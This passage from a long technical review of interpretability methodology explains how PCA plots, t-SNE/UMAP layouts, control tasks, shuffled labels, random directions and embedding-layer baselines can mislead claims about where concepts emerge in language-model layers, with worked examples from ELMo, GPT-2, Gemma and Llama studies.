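PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, and the difference between the classes may be a small part of that variance. Suppose the three largest sources of variation at a layer are text length (variance 20), topic (variance 6) and the concept. The class means are 4 apart along the concept's direction, and each class has a standard deviation of 1 there, so with classes of equal size the total variance in that direction is $1+2^2=5$. A plot of the first two components shows length and topic, and the colours overlap completely, even though a classifier on the third component would be right 98 per cent of the time.

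*Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows how a nuisance variable can dominate a PCA plot. It examines models that reason through a short series of internal vectors instead of written words. In one of them, COCONUT, the first two components separate early reasoning steps from late ones, while the average paths for correct and incorrect answers lie almost on top of each other. The paper concludes that linear PCA can't separate correct from incorrect reasoning in this model. That holds for the two plotted components, but a classifier might still separate correct from incorrect reasoning using the others.

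The opposite error occurs when a nuisance variable differs between the classes. If the harmful prompts in a contrast set are longer than the benign ones, they may form a neat cluster along the length axis. Held-out prompts from the same set would fall into the same clusters, so testing on them doesn't expose the mistake.

PCA can also give the same axes for very different data, because it depends only on the covariance. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with a single normally distributed cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur, all with the same principal components.

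### Axes that change between layers

Researchers often fit PCA separately at each layer. In the example above, suppose the variance due to topic falls from 6 to 4 at the next layer and nothing else changes. The concept, with a variance of 5, becomes the second component and so appears in the plot. The plot now shows two clusters 4 standard deviations apart, although the classes were just as far apart one layer earlier. The signs of the axes can also flip between layers, which makes clusters seem to swap sides.

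Plots of different layers are easier to compare if they use the same axes. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) describes software that can fit PCA to one set of activations and apply it to another, with the same axis limits. But axes fitted to all the layers together give more weight to the late layers if activations grow with depth, so it makes sense to rescale each layer first. Even then, two shared axes may miss a direction that matters at only a few layers.

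A few extreme points can dominate the axes too. Ning and colleagues point out that the very large activations at the first position of a text can hide the structure among the other tokens. They also fit PCA without subtracting the mean, to keep the origin fixed in the plot. When activations share a large offset, the first axis of an uncentered fit points mostly along that offset and shows little about how the activations differ.

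### Plots that use the labels

Some projections use the labels to set their axes. Partial least squares, for example, finds directions that vary with the labels. For two classes of equal size, its first axis is exactly the difference-of-means direction, so a plot of the examples used to fit it shows separate clusters even when the labels are random.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is even more prone to this. With more dimensions than texts, it can produce the data piling described earlier, which most researchers would find suspicious. Reducing the data with PCA first makes the plot look natural but doesn't remove the artefact. With 100 texts and 50 principal components, LDA still places two random classes about 2 standard deviations apart. Fitting the axes on one set of texts and plotting a different set fixes this, because random classes would then overlap.

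### Distances in t-SNE and UMAP plots

Two other popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, arrange the points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close, instead of projecting them onto straight axes as PCA does. UMAP, for instance, first builds a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, then looks for a two-dimensional layout that preserves those links.

t-SNE and UMAP can reveal groups that PCA misses, but they distort the distances between groups. Two clusters can appear far apart only because few links connect them. Cluster sizes are also unreliable, because t-SNE adapts to local density and so tends to draw tight and loose clusters at a similar size. Ning and colleagues prefer UMAP because it preserves the overall arrangement better than t-SNE, but they note that its layout depends on settings such as the number of neighbours and the minimum distance between points. A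 wider gap in the layer 20 plot than in the layer 10 plot is therefore not evidence that the classes moved apart.

Standard t-SNE also has no rule for placing new points, so a researcher can't fit it on training texts and then plot held-out ones. UMAP allows this. With either method, it is safer to test an apparent cluster with a classifier in the original space.

### PCA fitted on training data only

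In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used PCA as one step in measuring whether activations reveal what a model is doing as it writes out its reasoning, such as recalling a formula, making a deduction or doing arithmetic. GPT-5 labelled spans of the text with eight such operations. The researchers fitted PCA on training spans, kept 128 components, applied LDA to them, and scored held-out spans without refitting. Their cluster plots also show held-out spans, but they treat the plots only as illustrations.

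PCA doesn't use labels, so fitting it on all the data would leak much less than fitting LDA that way. But with few examples, its components are biased towards the examples it was fitted on, and the held-out spans would no longer be new data.

To check whether LDA had created the separation, they scored the held-out spans without LDA, along difference-of-means directions in the PCA space. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the eight operations, alongside results for classifiers given only a span's words or only its position in the reasoning. The two PCA columns are also averaged over a range of intermediate layers.

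| Model | PCA, average over span | PCA, middle token | Words only | Position only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.849 | 0.718 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.914 | 0.862 | 0.854 | 0.708 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.872 | 0.793 | 0.802 | 0.751 |

The separation doesn't depend on LDA. Jeong and colleagues also shuffled the training labels 1,000 times and refitted the full procedure, including LDA, at every layer. The real labels scored better than the shuffled ones at p < 0.001 in all 96 combinations of model, operation, token choice and metric.

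Activations averaged over a span score 0.06 to 0.09 higher than the words alone. At the middle token, the advantage shrinks to 0.02 or less in the Qwen models and disappears in Gemma. Much of the information about the operation in the activations is therefore also in the wording. Adding LDA raises Gemma's scores, to 0.899 for the span average.

Two flaws make these figures less precise. For Qwen3-8B, 14 of the 608 questions appear in both the training and test data, which is probably too few to matter much. The labels add more uncertainty, since GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 spans.

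Jeong and colleagues also report that separability peaks in the middle layers. The table can't confirm this because it averages over layers. The peak comes from the LDA scores at the middle token of each span. Averaging over the whole span often gives strong separation starting in earlier layers, so the depth at which an operation seems to emerge depends partly on which tokens the researcher reads.

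## Part-of-speech tagging in ELMo: a control task that reorders the layers

Jeong and colleagues found that a classifier given only the words of a span scored almost as well as some of their probes on activations. A high held-out score may therefore mean only that a probe can recognise words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how well a probe can do by memorising words, and applying it reversed the usual ranking of two layers.

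ELMo, a language model from 2018, is a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and carries a running state forward instead of using attention. It reads in both directions and has two recurrent layers above its word vectors. Hewitt and Liang trained the probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb, from the word's activation at one layer. They used about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text hand-labelled with 45 tags, for training and scored the probes on other sentences.

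### A random tag for every word

To build a control task, the researcher draws a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, and every occurrence of the word keeps that tag. If the researcher draws the past-tense verb tag for "cat", every "cat" in the training and test sentences gets that tag. Hewitt and Liang drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies. No grammatical rule predicts these tags, so a probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

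An ordinary held-out test doesn't expose this memorising, because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. A probe that has learned the random tag for "cat" in training will tag "cat" correctly in every test sentence. Its highest expected score is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

Memorising helps with the real task too, since many English words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe can label "the" correctly in any sentence without reading anything about grammar from the activation. Selectivity measures how much better the probe does on the real task than on the control:

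$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{real}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

A probe that could memorise random tags may not have needed to memorise the real ones, so a selectivity of 26 points doesn't mean that 26 points of the accuracy come from grammar and the rest from memory.

### Two layers, two rankings

The table gives results for a linear probe and a multilayer probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer. The random-tag column is the accuracy minus the selectivity.

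| Probe | ELMo layer | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Multilayer | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Multilayer | 2 | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |

With both probes, accuracy is slightly higher at layer 1, but selectivity is clearly higher at layer 2. Several earlier studies had found layer 1 better for part of speech. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1's higher accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier to read at that layer because it is closer to the word vectors.

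That is plausible, but the higher selectivity doesn't show that layer 2 represents part of speech better. Between the two layers, the linear probe's accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the real tags and 6.0 points on the random ones, so the entire gain in selectivity comes from words becoming harder to recognise. A curve of selectivity against depth could therefore rise steadily while the concept becomes no easier to read, and someone might mistake the rise for emergence. Plotting the two accuracies separately avoids this.

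The ranking is also less consistent than Hewitt and Liang claim. Their second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. For the control, they randomly assigned each distinct word to point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. They write that layer 2 was more selective with every probe, but in their table the simpler of two probes is more selective at layer 1 (6.7) than at layer 2 (6.2).

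The multilayer probe's extra capacity adds very little accuracy on parts of speech, yet the probe learns over 90 per cent of the random tags at layer 1. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy fell to 80.6 per cent on the random tags but stayed at about 97 per cent on the real ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not lower accuracy on the random tags.

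The larger probe also made errors of its own. It often labelled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the right tag is singular because the word is part of a company's name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them itself. If so, its output partly reflects computation in the probe rather than in ELMo.

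### From ELMo to transformers

The ranking of ELMo's two layers may not hold in a transformer, but a probe can memorise words in any architecture, so it can still score well by recognising a word instead of reading a property such as its part of speech. In a transformer, the residual stream at each word starts as that word's own vector, so the word's identity is easy to read at first. Later updates may make it harder to read.

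*Where meaning lives* (2026) still uses selectivity as its main measure for comparing layers, to locate psycholinguistic properties of words in transformers. But selectivity can mislead in both directions, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) shows for the Pythia models. For two grammatical properties, the length of a word's dependency link and the word's depth in the sentence's structure, selectivity rose steadily during training but stayed negative throughout. These properties depend heavily on context, so random labels attached to words were easier to decode than the properties themselves. The negative values don't mean that the activations lacked the information.

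The same paper's tasks on n-grams (short sequences of words) have the opposite problem. The training and test sets shared no n-grams, so memorised labels were useless and the control probes did worse than always predicting the average. Their R², the share of variance explained, was negative, so subtracting it made selectivity higher than the score on the real task. When the test set contains only new items, memorising can't raise the score, so there is no need to subtract a control score.

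A control can also show that a high score means very little. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used multilayer probes to try to decode an object's colour from six transformer models. The probes scored between 0.82 and 0.99 when the right answer only had to be among their ten best guesses, but control probes scored equally well, so the scores reflected only how common each answer was.

Control tasks that assign random labels to words are less useful when every activation comes from a full stop, as in many contrast sets. The researcher then has to find something else that recurs in both the training and test texts, such as a name, a topic or a template, and assign the random labels to that.

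### When good activations help with the control

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as ones that only the probe itself can learn. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) objects that this can't be right, because control accuracy would then depend only on the probe and be the same whichever network supplied the activations.

They compared GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a copy whose parameters they had reset to random values. They tested linear probes, multilayer probes and their own prompting method, which keeps GPT-2's weights fixed and trains a set of vectors placed before the text so that the model itself outputs the tag.

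| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, reset GPT-2 | Random tags, reset GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

All three methods learned the random tags much better from the trained network than from the reset copy. The two ways of judging a method also give conflicting results for prompting. It has the lowest selectivity on trained GPT-2, at 19.8 points, which would make it the worst method. But on the reset copy it barely beats always predicting the most common tag (12.6 per cent), so it seems to learn the least by itself.

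Li and colleagues are right that control accuracy depends on the activations. Although no network encodes the random tags, training may make words easier to tell apart, which would make the tags easier for a probe to learn. Selectivity is therefore a poor way to rank probing methods, and it penalises a layer that clearly represents both word identity and grammar.

The objection is less of a problem for the comparison of ELMo's layers, because Hewitt and Liang already attribute the difference between them to how easily a probe can recognise words at each layer. Control accuracy fell from 71.2 to 65.2 per cent between the layers, so it cannot depend only on the probe. But the objection does rule out treating selectivity as accuracy with the probe's contribution removed.

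Training doesn't always make words easier to recognise. When Hewitt and Liang probed an untrained recurrent network running on ELMo's trained word vectors, the linear probe learned 75.7 per cent of the random tags, more than at either trained recurrent layer. The result may differ from GPT-2's because Li and colleagues reset the whole model, whereas Hewitt and Liang kept the trained word vectors.

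### Shuffled labels

Many researchers use the term "control task" for a different test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, without requiring every occurrence of a word to get the same label. That requirement lets a probe reuse memorised labels on the test set. If every example gets its own random label, nothing learned in training applies to new examples, so held-out accuracy will be near chance even for a badly overfitted probe.

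Hong and Quan (2026) ran such a test in *To See or To Please* on three models that take both images and text. At the best layer, their real probes distinguished activations for a normal image from activations for a black one with at least 0.99 accuracy. For the control, they randomly split 1,000 normal-image activations into two groups of 500 and trained the same kind of probe to tell the groups apart. Averaged over each model's layers, cross-validated accuracy was between 0.478 and 0.486, and it never exceeded 0.53. With 1,000 examples, chance alone typically moves accuracy by about 0.016, so these results are what guessing would produce.

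A held-out shuffled-label score can reveal a fault in the test, such as the same text appearing with the same label in both the training and test data, but it doesn't show how much noise a probe fitted. It can also confirm the chance level, which isn't always obvious. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels for a nested-bracket task had an accuracy of about 0.242 at every layer, the same as guessing from position alone, while probes trained on the real labels reached 1.000.

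*Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each multiple-choice question one random answer letter and uses cross-validation to test the probe on questions it hasn't seen. No probe, however large, could have learned the letters of unseen questions, so the control score always sits at chance. Subtracting that score doesn't measure memorising, so the resulting selectivity of over 25 points doesn't support the paper's claim that the linear probe's accuracy isn't explained by its capacity.

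*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) also uses random labels, but notes that they don't measure a probe's capacity. The random labels made little difference to its results. Across the first layer of one model, accuracy on three tasks rose by an average of 26.71 points and selectivity by 26.70.

### Random directions

Comparing the chosen direction with random directions shows whether it separates the classes better than an arbitrary one, but can't reveal overfitting.

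*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used this control when testing whether six models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, represent the difference between a test and a conversation with a real user. The paper computed a difference-of-means direction from 16 pairs of short prompts and tested it on 100 real user prompts and 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark. The direction's AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, while random directions averaged about 0.5 at every layer.

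The average AUROC of random directions had to be near 0.5. If a direction has an AUROC of 0.7, the opposite direction has an AUROC of 0.3, and a random draw is equally likely to produce either. The spread between draws shows how well arbitrary directions separate the prompts. Heidari and colleagues report a narrow spread around 0.5, so these directions did separate the prompts poorly.

Random directions can do much better once the researcher chooses their sign. An experiment with Llama-2-7b-chat used the Utility dataset, which contains pairs of sentences where one describes a more pleasant situation. The researchers projected the difference between the two sentences' activations onto a direction and used the result to predict which sentence was more pleasant. A trained linear classifier was right about 83 per cent of the time. Random directions reached about 60 per cent in later layers after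 the researchers oriented them towards the more pleasant side.

This is not overfitting, since choosing a sign adds almost nothing by chance in a test set of about 4,800 pairs. The reason is that a large enough difference between two classes shows up along most directions. In $d$ dimensions, the squared distance between two class means along a random direction averages $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/d$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the means. The variance within each class averages $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W/d$. The typical standardised gap is therefore about

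$$\sqrt{\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2/d}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W/d}}=\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W}}=S$$

Henry tracks this score across layers. Random directions with the correct sign separate the classes better where $S$ is higher, so the right baseline for a chosen direction can be well above 50 per cent. In the later layers of Llama-2-7b-chat, a supposed utility direction with 62 per cent accuracy would be hardly better than an arbitrary one.

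Heidari and colleagues also compared their direction with random ones on a measure that ignores sign. They took the absolute correlation, across prompts, between the score along a direction and another model's rating of how clearly the response mentioned being tested. For their direction, it peaked below 0.19 in every model. Random directions reached a higher peak in four of the six models, so even the best layer in those four gave no evidence of a link.

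### Untrained networks

The shuffled-label and random-direction controls both leave the network unchanged. A third control keeps the labels and the fitting procedure but replaces the trained weights with random ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this control. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because the standard analysis they ran did not correct for the number of brain regions tested, it found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper argues that interpretability methods produce similar false findings, and that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives.

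Its first example uses a fully randomized BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several principal components correlated at p < 0.05 with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance in cross-validation. Correcting for the number of correlations tested would remove the significant correlations, as in the salmon study.

A probe can succeed on an untrained network because even random weights give each word its own vector, and the average of these vectors over a sentence still carries information about which words it contains. The probe can then learn from labelled reviews that "terrible" indicates a negative review, even though the network has learned nothing.

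The paper then compares trained models with 100 randomised copies on three tasks. For the sentiment of 1,000 sentences, every layer of trained BERT was far better than guessing, but none was significantly better than the random copies. The advantage over the copies grew in later layers, though, so the test may have been too weak to detect what training added. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

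The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m. Here the random copies kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. The random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers improved it slightly. A probe can read the coordinates from the trained model's last layer, but most of that information was already in the word vectors.

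A claim about emergence therefore depends on how much the trained network outscores the untrained one at the same depth. Shuffled labels can't measure this difference, because the real labels carry information about the words whether or not the network has been trained. The difference also depends on which weights the researcher randomises. Randomising all of them measures what training contributed as a whole, while keeping the trained word vectors and randomising the rest measures what the trained layers added to those vectors.

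A layer may have learned something even if a probe scores hardly better on it than on an untrained network. In the ELMo study, the linear probe reached 96.3 per cent on the untrained recurrent network and 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer, but its accuracy on the random tags was about 10 points lower on the second layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied less on word identity there and more on something the model had learned. This is a better use of the control task than ranking layers by selectivity, because the two networks are almost equal on the real task.

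### Random labels for positions

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) applies the idea behind control tasks to positions in a chain of thought instead of words. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

They took the activation at each token of the reasoning and patched it into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. They trained linear probes to predict this label from the activation alone, keeping all the activations for a question on the same side of the train-test split. Across 25 tasks, the average held-out AUROC was 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

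Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score well by detecting how far into the reasoning a token is. Testing the probe on new questions wouldn't reveal this, because they have the same positions. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two sets of control labels to measure the effect.

The first set gives every position one fixed random label, as Hewitt and Liang gave every word one fixed random tag. A probe can predict these labels only by identifying the position. The second set shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the labels no longer depend on the question.

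| Model | Real labels | One random label per position | Labels shuffled within each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The probes can partly identify positions, but success rates by position explain little of the real score. The second control is more relevant here because it keeps the pattern that a probe could exploit. That control doesn't rule out that the probes recognise easy questions, where many activations recover the answer. Testing that would require comparing activations that recover the answer with activations that fail to, within the same question.

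Mehrafarin and Konstas point out that selectivity against the second control is positive for all 50 probes at these layers. But positive selectivity is a weak criterion. For Qwen on a task about causal judgements, selectivity was positive even though the real AUROC was only 0.524, because the control scored about 0.48.

The choice of control also affects comparisons between layers. From layer 27 to layer 29 of Llama, the real AUROC rises by 0.017. Selectivity rises by 0.027 against the first control, because positions become slightly harder to identify, and by 0.017 against the second.

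## Sentiment and negated sentiment in Gemma 3 1B: what a rise from chance looks like

A probe that succeeds on an untrained network is mostly detecting which words are in the text. A test that takes less compute is to run the probe on the input embedding, the vectors that a model looks up for its tokens before any layer processes them. If the probe scores as well there as it does deeper in the network, its score isn't evidence that a layer formed the concept.

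Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, compared two tasks against this embedding-layer baseline. The blog post is not peer reviewed and covers only Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers. Leung averaged the activations over all the tokens of a prompt and trained a linear probe at the embedding and after every layer.

In the plain task, the probe classified adjectives in fixed sentence templates as positive or negative. The task had 144 training prompts and 48 held-out prompts, and no sentiment word appeared in both sets. The negated task had 192 training prompts and 64 held-out prompts. In it, "not" could reverse the adjective, so "not terrible" counted as positive. The table shows held-out accuracy, with the embedding as layer 0.

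| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentiment | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Negated sentiment | 50% | 59% | 64% | 56% | 73% | 88% | 97% | 98% | 100% |

After layer 8, the negated task stays at 100 per cent, while the plain task dips to between 96 and 98 per cent in the deepest layers. Both tasks have the same best score, so reporting only that score would hide this difference.

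### Why new words don't hide the answer

Leung used different sentiment words in the two sets so that the probe couldn't memorise them. The probe can still detect sentiment from the embedding, because a model's embedding gives similar vectors to words with similar uses. "Glorious" lies near "wonderful", so a direction that separates the training adjectives also separates adjectives that weren't in the training set.

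Researchers can build concept directions from the embedding table alone, without any texts and without running the model. *Gemma Emotion Vectors*, a release of directions for 171 emotions in a larger Gemma model, includes a baseline set built this way, which can be compared with the directions taken from the model's 46 layers.

### A label that the words can't give away

In the negated task, the label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of whether the adjective is negative and whether the prompt contains "not". The overall sentiment is negative if exactly one of these is true.

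| Text | Negative adjective? | "Not" present? | Overall sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | No | No | Positive |
| not wonderful | No | Yes | Negative |
| terrible | Yes | No | Negative |
| not terrible | Yes | Yes | Positive |

Each adjective appears equally often with both labels, and so does "not". No single word helps, and adding up evidence from several words doesn't help either. To see why, suppose a linear classifier gives every word a weight, adds the weights, and calls the text positive if the total is above zero. Let $c$ be the contribution of the template and the intercept, $p$ the weight of "wonderful", $q$ the weight of "terrible" and $n$ the weight of "not". A perfect classifier needs

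$$c+p>0,\qquad c+q+n>0,\qquad c+p+n<0,\qquad c+q<0$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $2c+p+q+n>0$. Adding the last two gives $2c+p+q+n<0$, which is a contradiction, so no such classifier exists.

Leung's probe uses an average of word vectors instead of a sum, but the proof still works. If we multiply each text's score by its number of tokens, the total for the two positive texts again equals the total for the two negative texts. The failure at layer 0 therefore follows from the design and would occur with any model.

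A linear classifier can still get three of the four cases right, for example by answering "positive" only when the adjective is positive and "not" is absent. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* pointed out that a classifier can therefore reach about 75 per cent accuracy without computing the exclusive-or. Logistic regression, which Leung used, tends to score closer to 50 per cent on balanced data because the four cases pull its weights in opposite directions. But on a small sample it can score anywhere between 50 and 75 per cent.

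Accuracy at layers 1 to 4 never exceeds 75 per cent, so a probe could reach those scores from the adjective and the "not" separately. Layer 5, at 88 per cent, is the first layer with good evidence that the probe can read the combination itself. Leung, however, treats the whole climb from layer 1 to layer 8 as the region where the model makes the combination readable, and borrows Henry's term "allocation zone" for it.

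The sample is also too small to locate the end of the climb precisely. Accuracy rises from 97 to 100 per cent between layers 6 and 8 because the probe gets two more of the 64 prompts right. At layers 1 to 3, it gets 38, 41 and 36 right, where guessing typically gives between 28 and 36.

### A control that scores below chance

Leung also computed selectivity, with shuffled labels as the control. For plain sentiment, it peaked at 0.73 at layer 3. But if a probe is always right and its control guesses between two balanced classes, selectivity is 0.50. A selectivity of 0.73 implies that the control was right on only 13 of 48 prompts, or 27 per cent. Guessing would get about 24 right, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so 13 is very unusual for independent guesses.

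The most likely explanation is that Leung scored the control against the real labels of the held-out prompts. Shuffling usually leaves the real classes unevenly split. With 144 labels, one of the new classes of 72 typically gets about 39 truly positive prompts and the other gets 33. Because the real classes lie so far apart, even that small imbalance can tilt the control probe towards or away from the real sentiment direction. The probe then tends to classify held-out prompts that share adjectives and templates correctly or incorrectly as a group. A different shuffle could just as easily have given a control accuracy of 73 per cent and a selectivity of 0.27.

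How the data are split can have a similar effect. In the LessWrong discussion, some probes scored well below 50 per cent, and the post's author traced this to splitting a small balanced dataset into training and test sets. If statements about India are true more often than average in the training set, they must be true less often in the test set, so a probe that learns the pattern does worse than chance. Leung's templates could cause the same problem if he shuffled the labels before splitting the prompts.

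Averaging over many shuffles would bring the control back to about 50 per cent. But Leung's conclusion that the probe isn't fitting noise doesn't depend on this averaging, because noise is very unlikely to produce 48 correct answers out of 48.

### What happens after the ceiling

Once accuracy reaches 100 per cent, it can't show whether the classes move further apart. A classifier can reach 99.9 per cent accuracy on two normally distributed classes whose means are 6 standard deviations apart. If a later layer increased that distance to 12 standard deviations, a test on 64 prompts would almost certainly show no difference. Leung acknowledges that his design can't measure this distance.

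The flat curve for plain sentiment likewise shows only that the model's layers weren't needed to make sentiment readable in these prompts. They may still have strengthened it or combined it with other information.

Averaging over tokens makes the rise even harder to interpret. A probe on the average can succeed as soon as one token carries the combination, even if the token that produces the model's answer doesn't have it yet. But if only one token in ten carries it, averaging shrinks that signal to a tenth, which might delay the rise.

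The meaning of the baseline also depends on which token the probe reads. If Leung had read only the full stop at the end of each prompt, plain sentiment would also have started at 50 per cent, because the full stop has the same embedding in every text. Its curve might then have looked much like the one for negated sentiment. The embedding-layer baseline has to cover every word of the text to show what can be learned from the words alone, even if the probe reads just one token at later layers.

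### From readable to used

The experiment supports the claim that a linear probe can read negated sentiment from Gemma 3 1B by layer 8. Leung notes that this doesn't show where the model computes the sentiment, and he proposes activation patching as the next step.

Two groups have used interventions to trace negation in other models. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". By layer 4, a classifier could tell almost perfectly from the activations at the end of the negated phrase whether "not" came before it. Attention only has to copy the word "not" to a later position for this to work, while predicting Leung's label requires more.

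Zhou and colleagues tested which layers mattered for the answer by stopping the last token from drawing information from earlier words, a few layers at a time. Accuracy on negated prompts fell most when they did this around layer 14, ten layers after "not" had become readable. Around layer 17 the same intervention improved accuracy, because attention there favours words associated with the negated concept.

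The model's accuracy was only 50.5 per cent on negated prompts, compared with 95.2 per cent on the versions without negation. Adding "not" still shifted the output in the right direction in 97.4 per cent of pairs, but often by too little to change the answer. Blocking attention in the later layers as well raised accuracy on negated prompts to as much as 67.8 per cent.

The other study, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), used Gemma 3-12B-IT, a larger model from the same family as Leung's. The researchers asked it questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and patched individual attention paths. The effect of "not" on the words that specify the kind of answer ("the capital of") was largest at layers 8 to 11. From there it reached the last token mainly at layers 22 to 25, while the direct path from "not" to the last token contributed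 little. A probe on the average of all tokens could detect the early stage and miss the later one entirely.

Yoon and colleagues then subtracted the average change that negation causes at the last token. Among cases where the model had handled the negation correctly, this restored the original answer up to 48.6 per cent of the time at the best layer, which is good evidence that the model uses the information along that direction. The layer numbers don't carry over to Gemma 3 1B, a much smaller model.

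A probe can also read an exclusive-or that the model has no evident use for. The LessWrong post reports that probes on Llama-2-13B could do this for unrelated facts, such as whether a statement begins with "Alice" and whether it contains "not". One commenter suggested that this happens by accident, because a probe can pick up the difference if a model represents one fact slightly differently when the other is present. The effect may not be universal, since another commenter tried a similar combination on a different model and got no higher than 75 per cent.

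Leung could test for this by adding an arbitrary name to each prompt and probing for the exclusive-or of the name and the adjective's sentiment. If the curve for that probe also reached 100 per cent by layer 8, the rise for negated sentiment would be weak evidence that the model forms a concept of it.

### Subtracting the layer-0 score

In their circuit-tracing study, Palit and colleagues instead subtract the score at layer 0, the embedding, from the average probe score of the positive examples at each layer, and plot the result, so every curve starts at zero. They look for the belief point, the layer with the steepest single rise, among layers where the probe is nearly as accurate as at its best. The table gives these layers and the probe's held-out accuracy at each.

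| Concept | Layer in Gemma-2-2B | Layer in Llama-3.2-1B | Accuracy in Gemma | Accuracy in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 14 | 1 | 88.2% | 55.2% |
| Reasoning | 15 | 9 | 87.6% | 76.5% |
| Sentiment | 21 | 15 | 80.1% | 63.0% |
| Toxicity | 22 | 14 | 90.0% | 90.9% |

Palit and colleagues conclude from the Gemma curves that toxicity and sentiment consolidate late in the network and truthfulness in the middle. In Llama, the method places truthfulness at layer 1, where the probe is barely better than guessing.

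Subtraction can't remove the influence of word cues on these layers. It takes the same number off every point of a curve, so the rise between two layers doesn't change:

$$(S_\ell-S_0)-(S_{\ell-1}-S_0)=S_\ell-S_{\ell-1}$$

The belief point is therefore the same with or without it. Suppose an offensive word contributes 10 to the probe score at layer 0, and each layer increases that contribution by 5 per cent. By layer 22 it has grown to about 29. The centred curve has risen from 0 to about 19 and is steepest at the end, although no layer has added any information about toxicity.

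Something like this may well explain the late belief point for toxicity. The training data pair toxic sentences with detoxified versions that keep the topic but not the offensive words. Palit and colleagues found that two first-layer features, which respond to slurs and expletives, dominate their predictions of the probe's score. Each is present in about half the prompts and shifts the predicted score by more than 17 points. They also report that toxicity is linearly readable from early layers in both models, so Gemma probably first recognises it before layer 22.

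Using only the positive examples causes another problem. If the activations of toxic and harmless texts both move by the same amount along the probe's direction, the average score of the toxic texts rises but the classes get no further apart. Plotting the standardised gap between the classes would correct for both this shift and growth in scale.

A negative centred score means only that the positive examples score lower than they did at layer 0. So the negative centred scores for reasoning from layer 6 to layer 14 don't establish that the model is temporarily pushed towards factual recall, as Palit and colleagues also conclude from them.

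### Giving the probe the words as well

A better way to account for the words is to let the probe see them at every layer. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on the embedding $B$ together with a layer's activation $x_\ell$, and another on the embedding alone. The difference in performance is what the layer adds:

$$\text{performance}(B,x_\ell)-\text{performance}(B)$$

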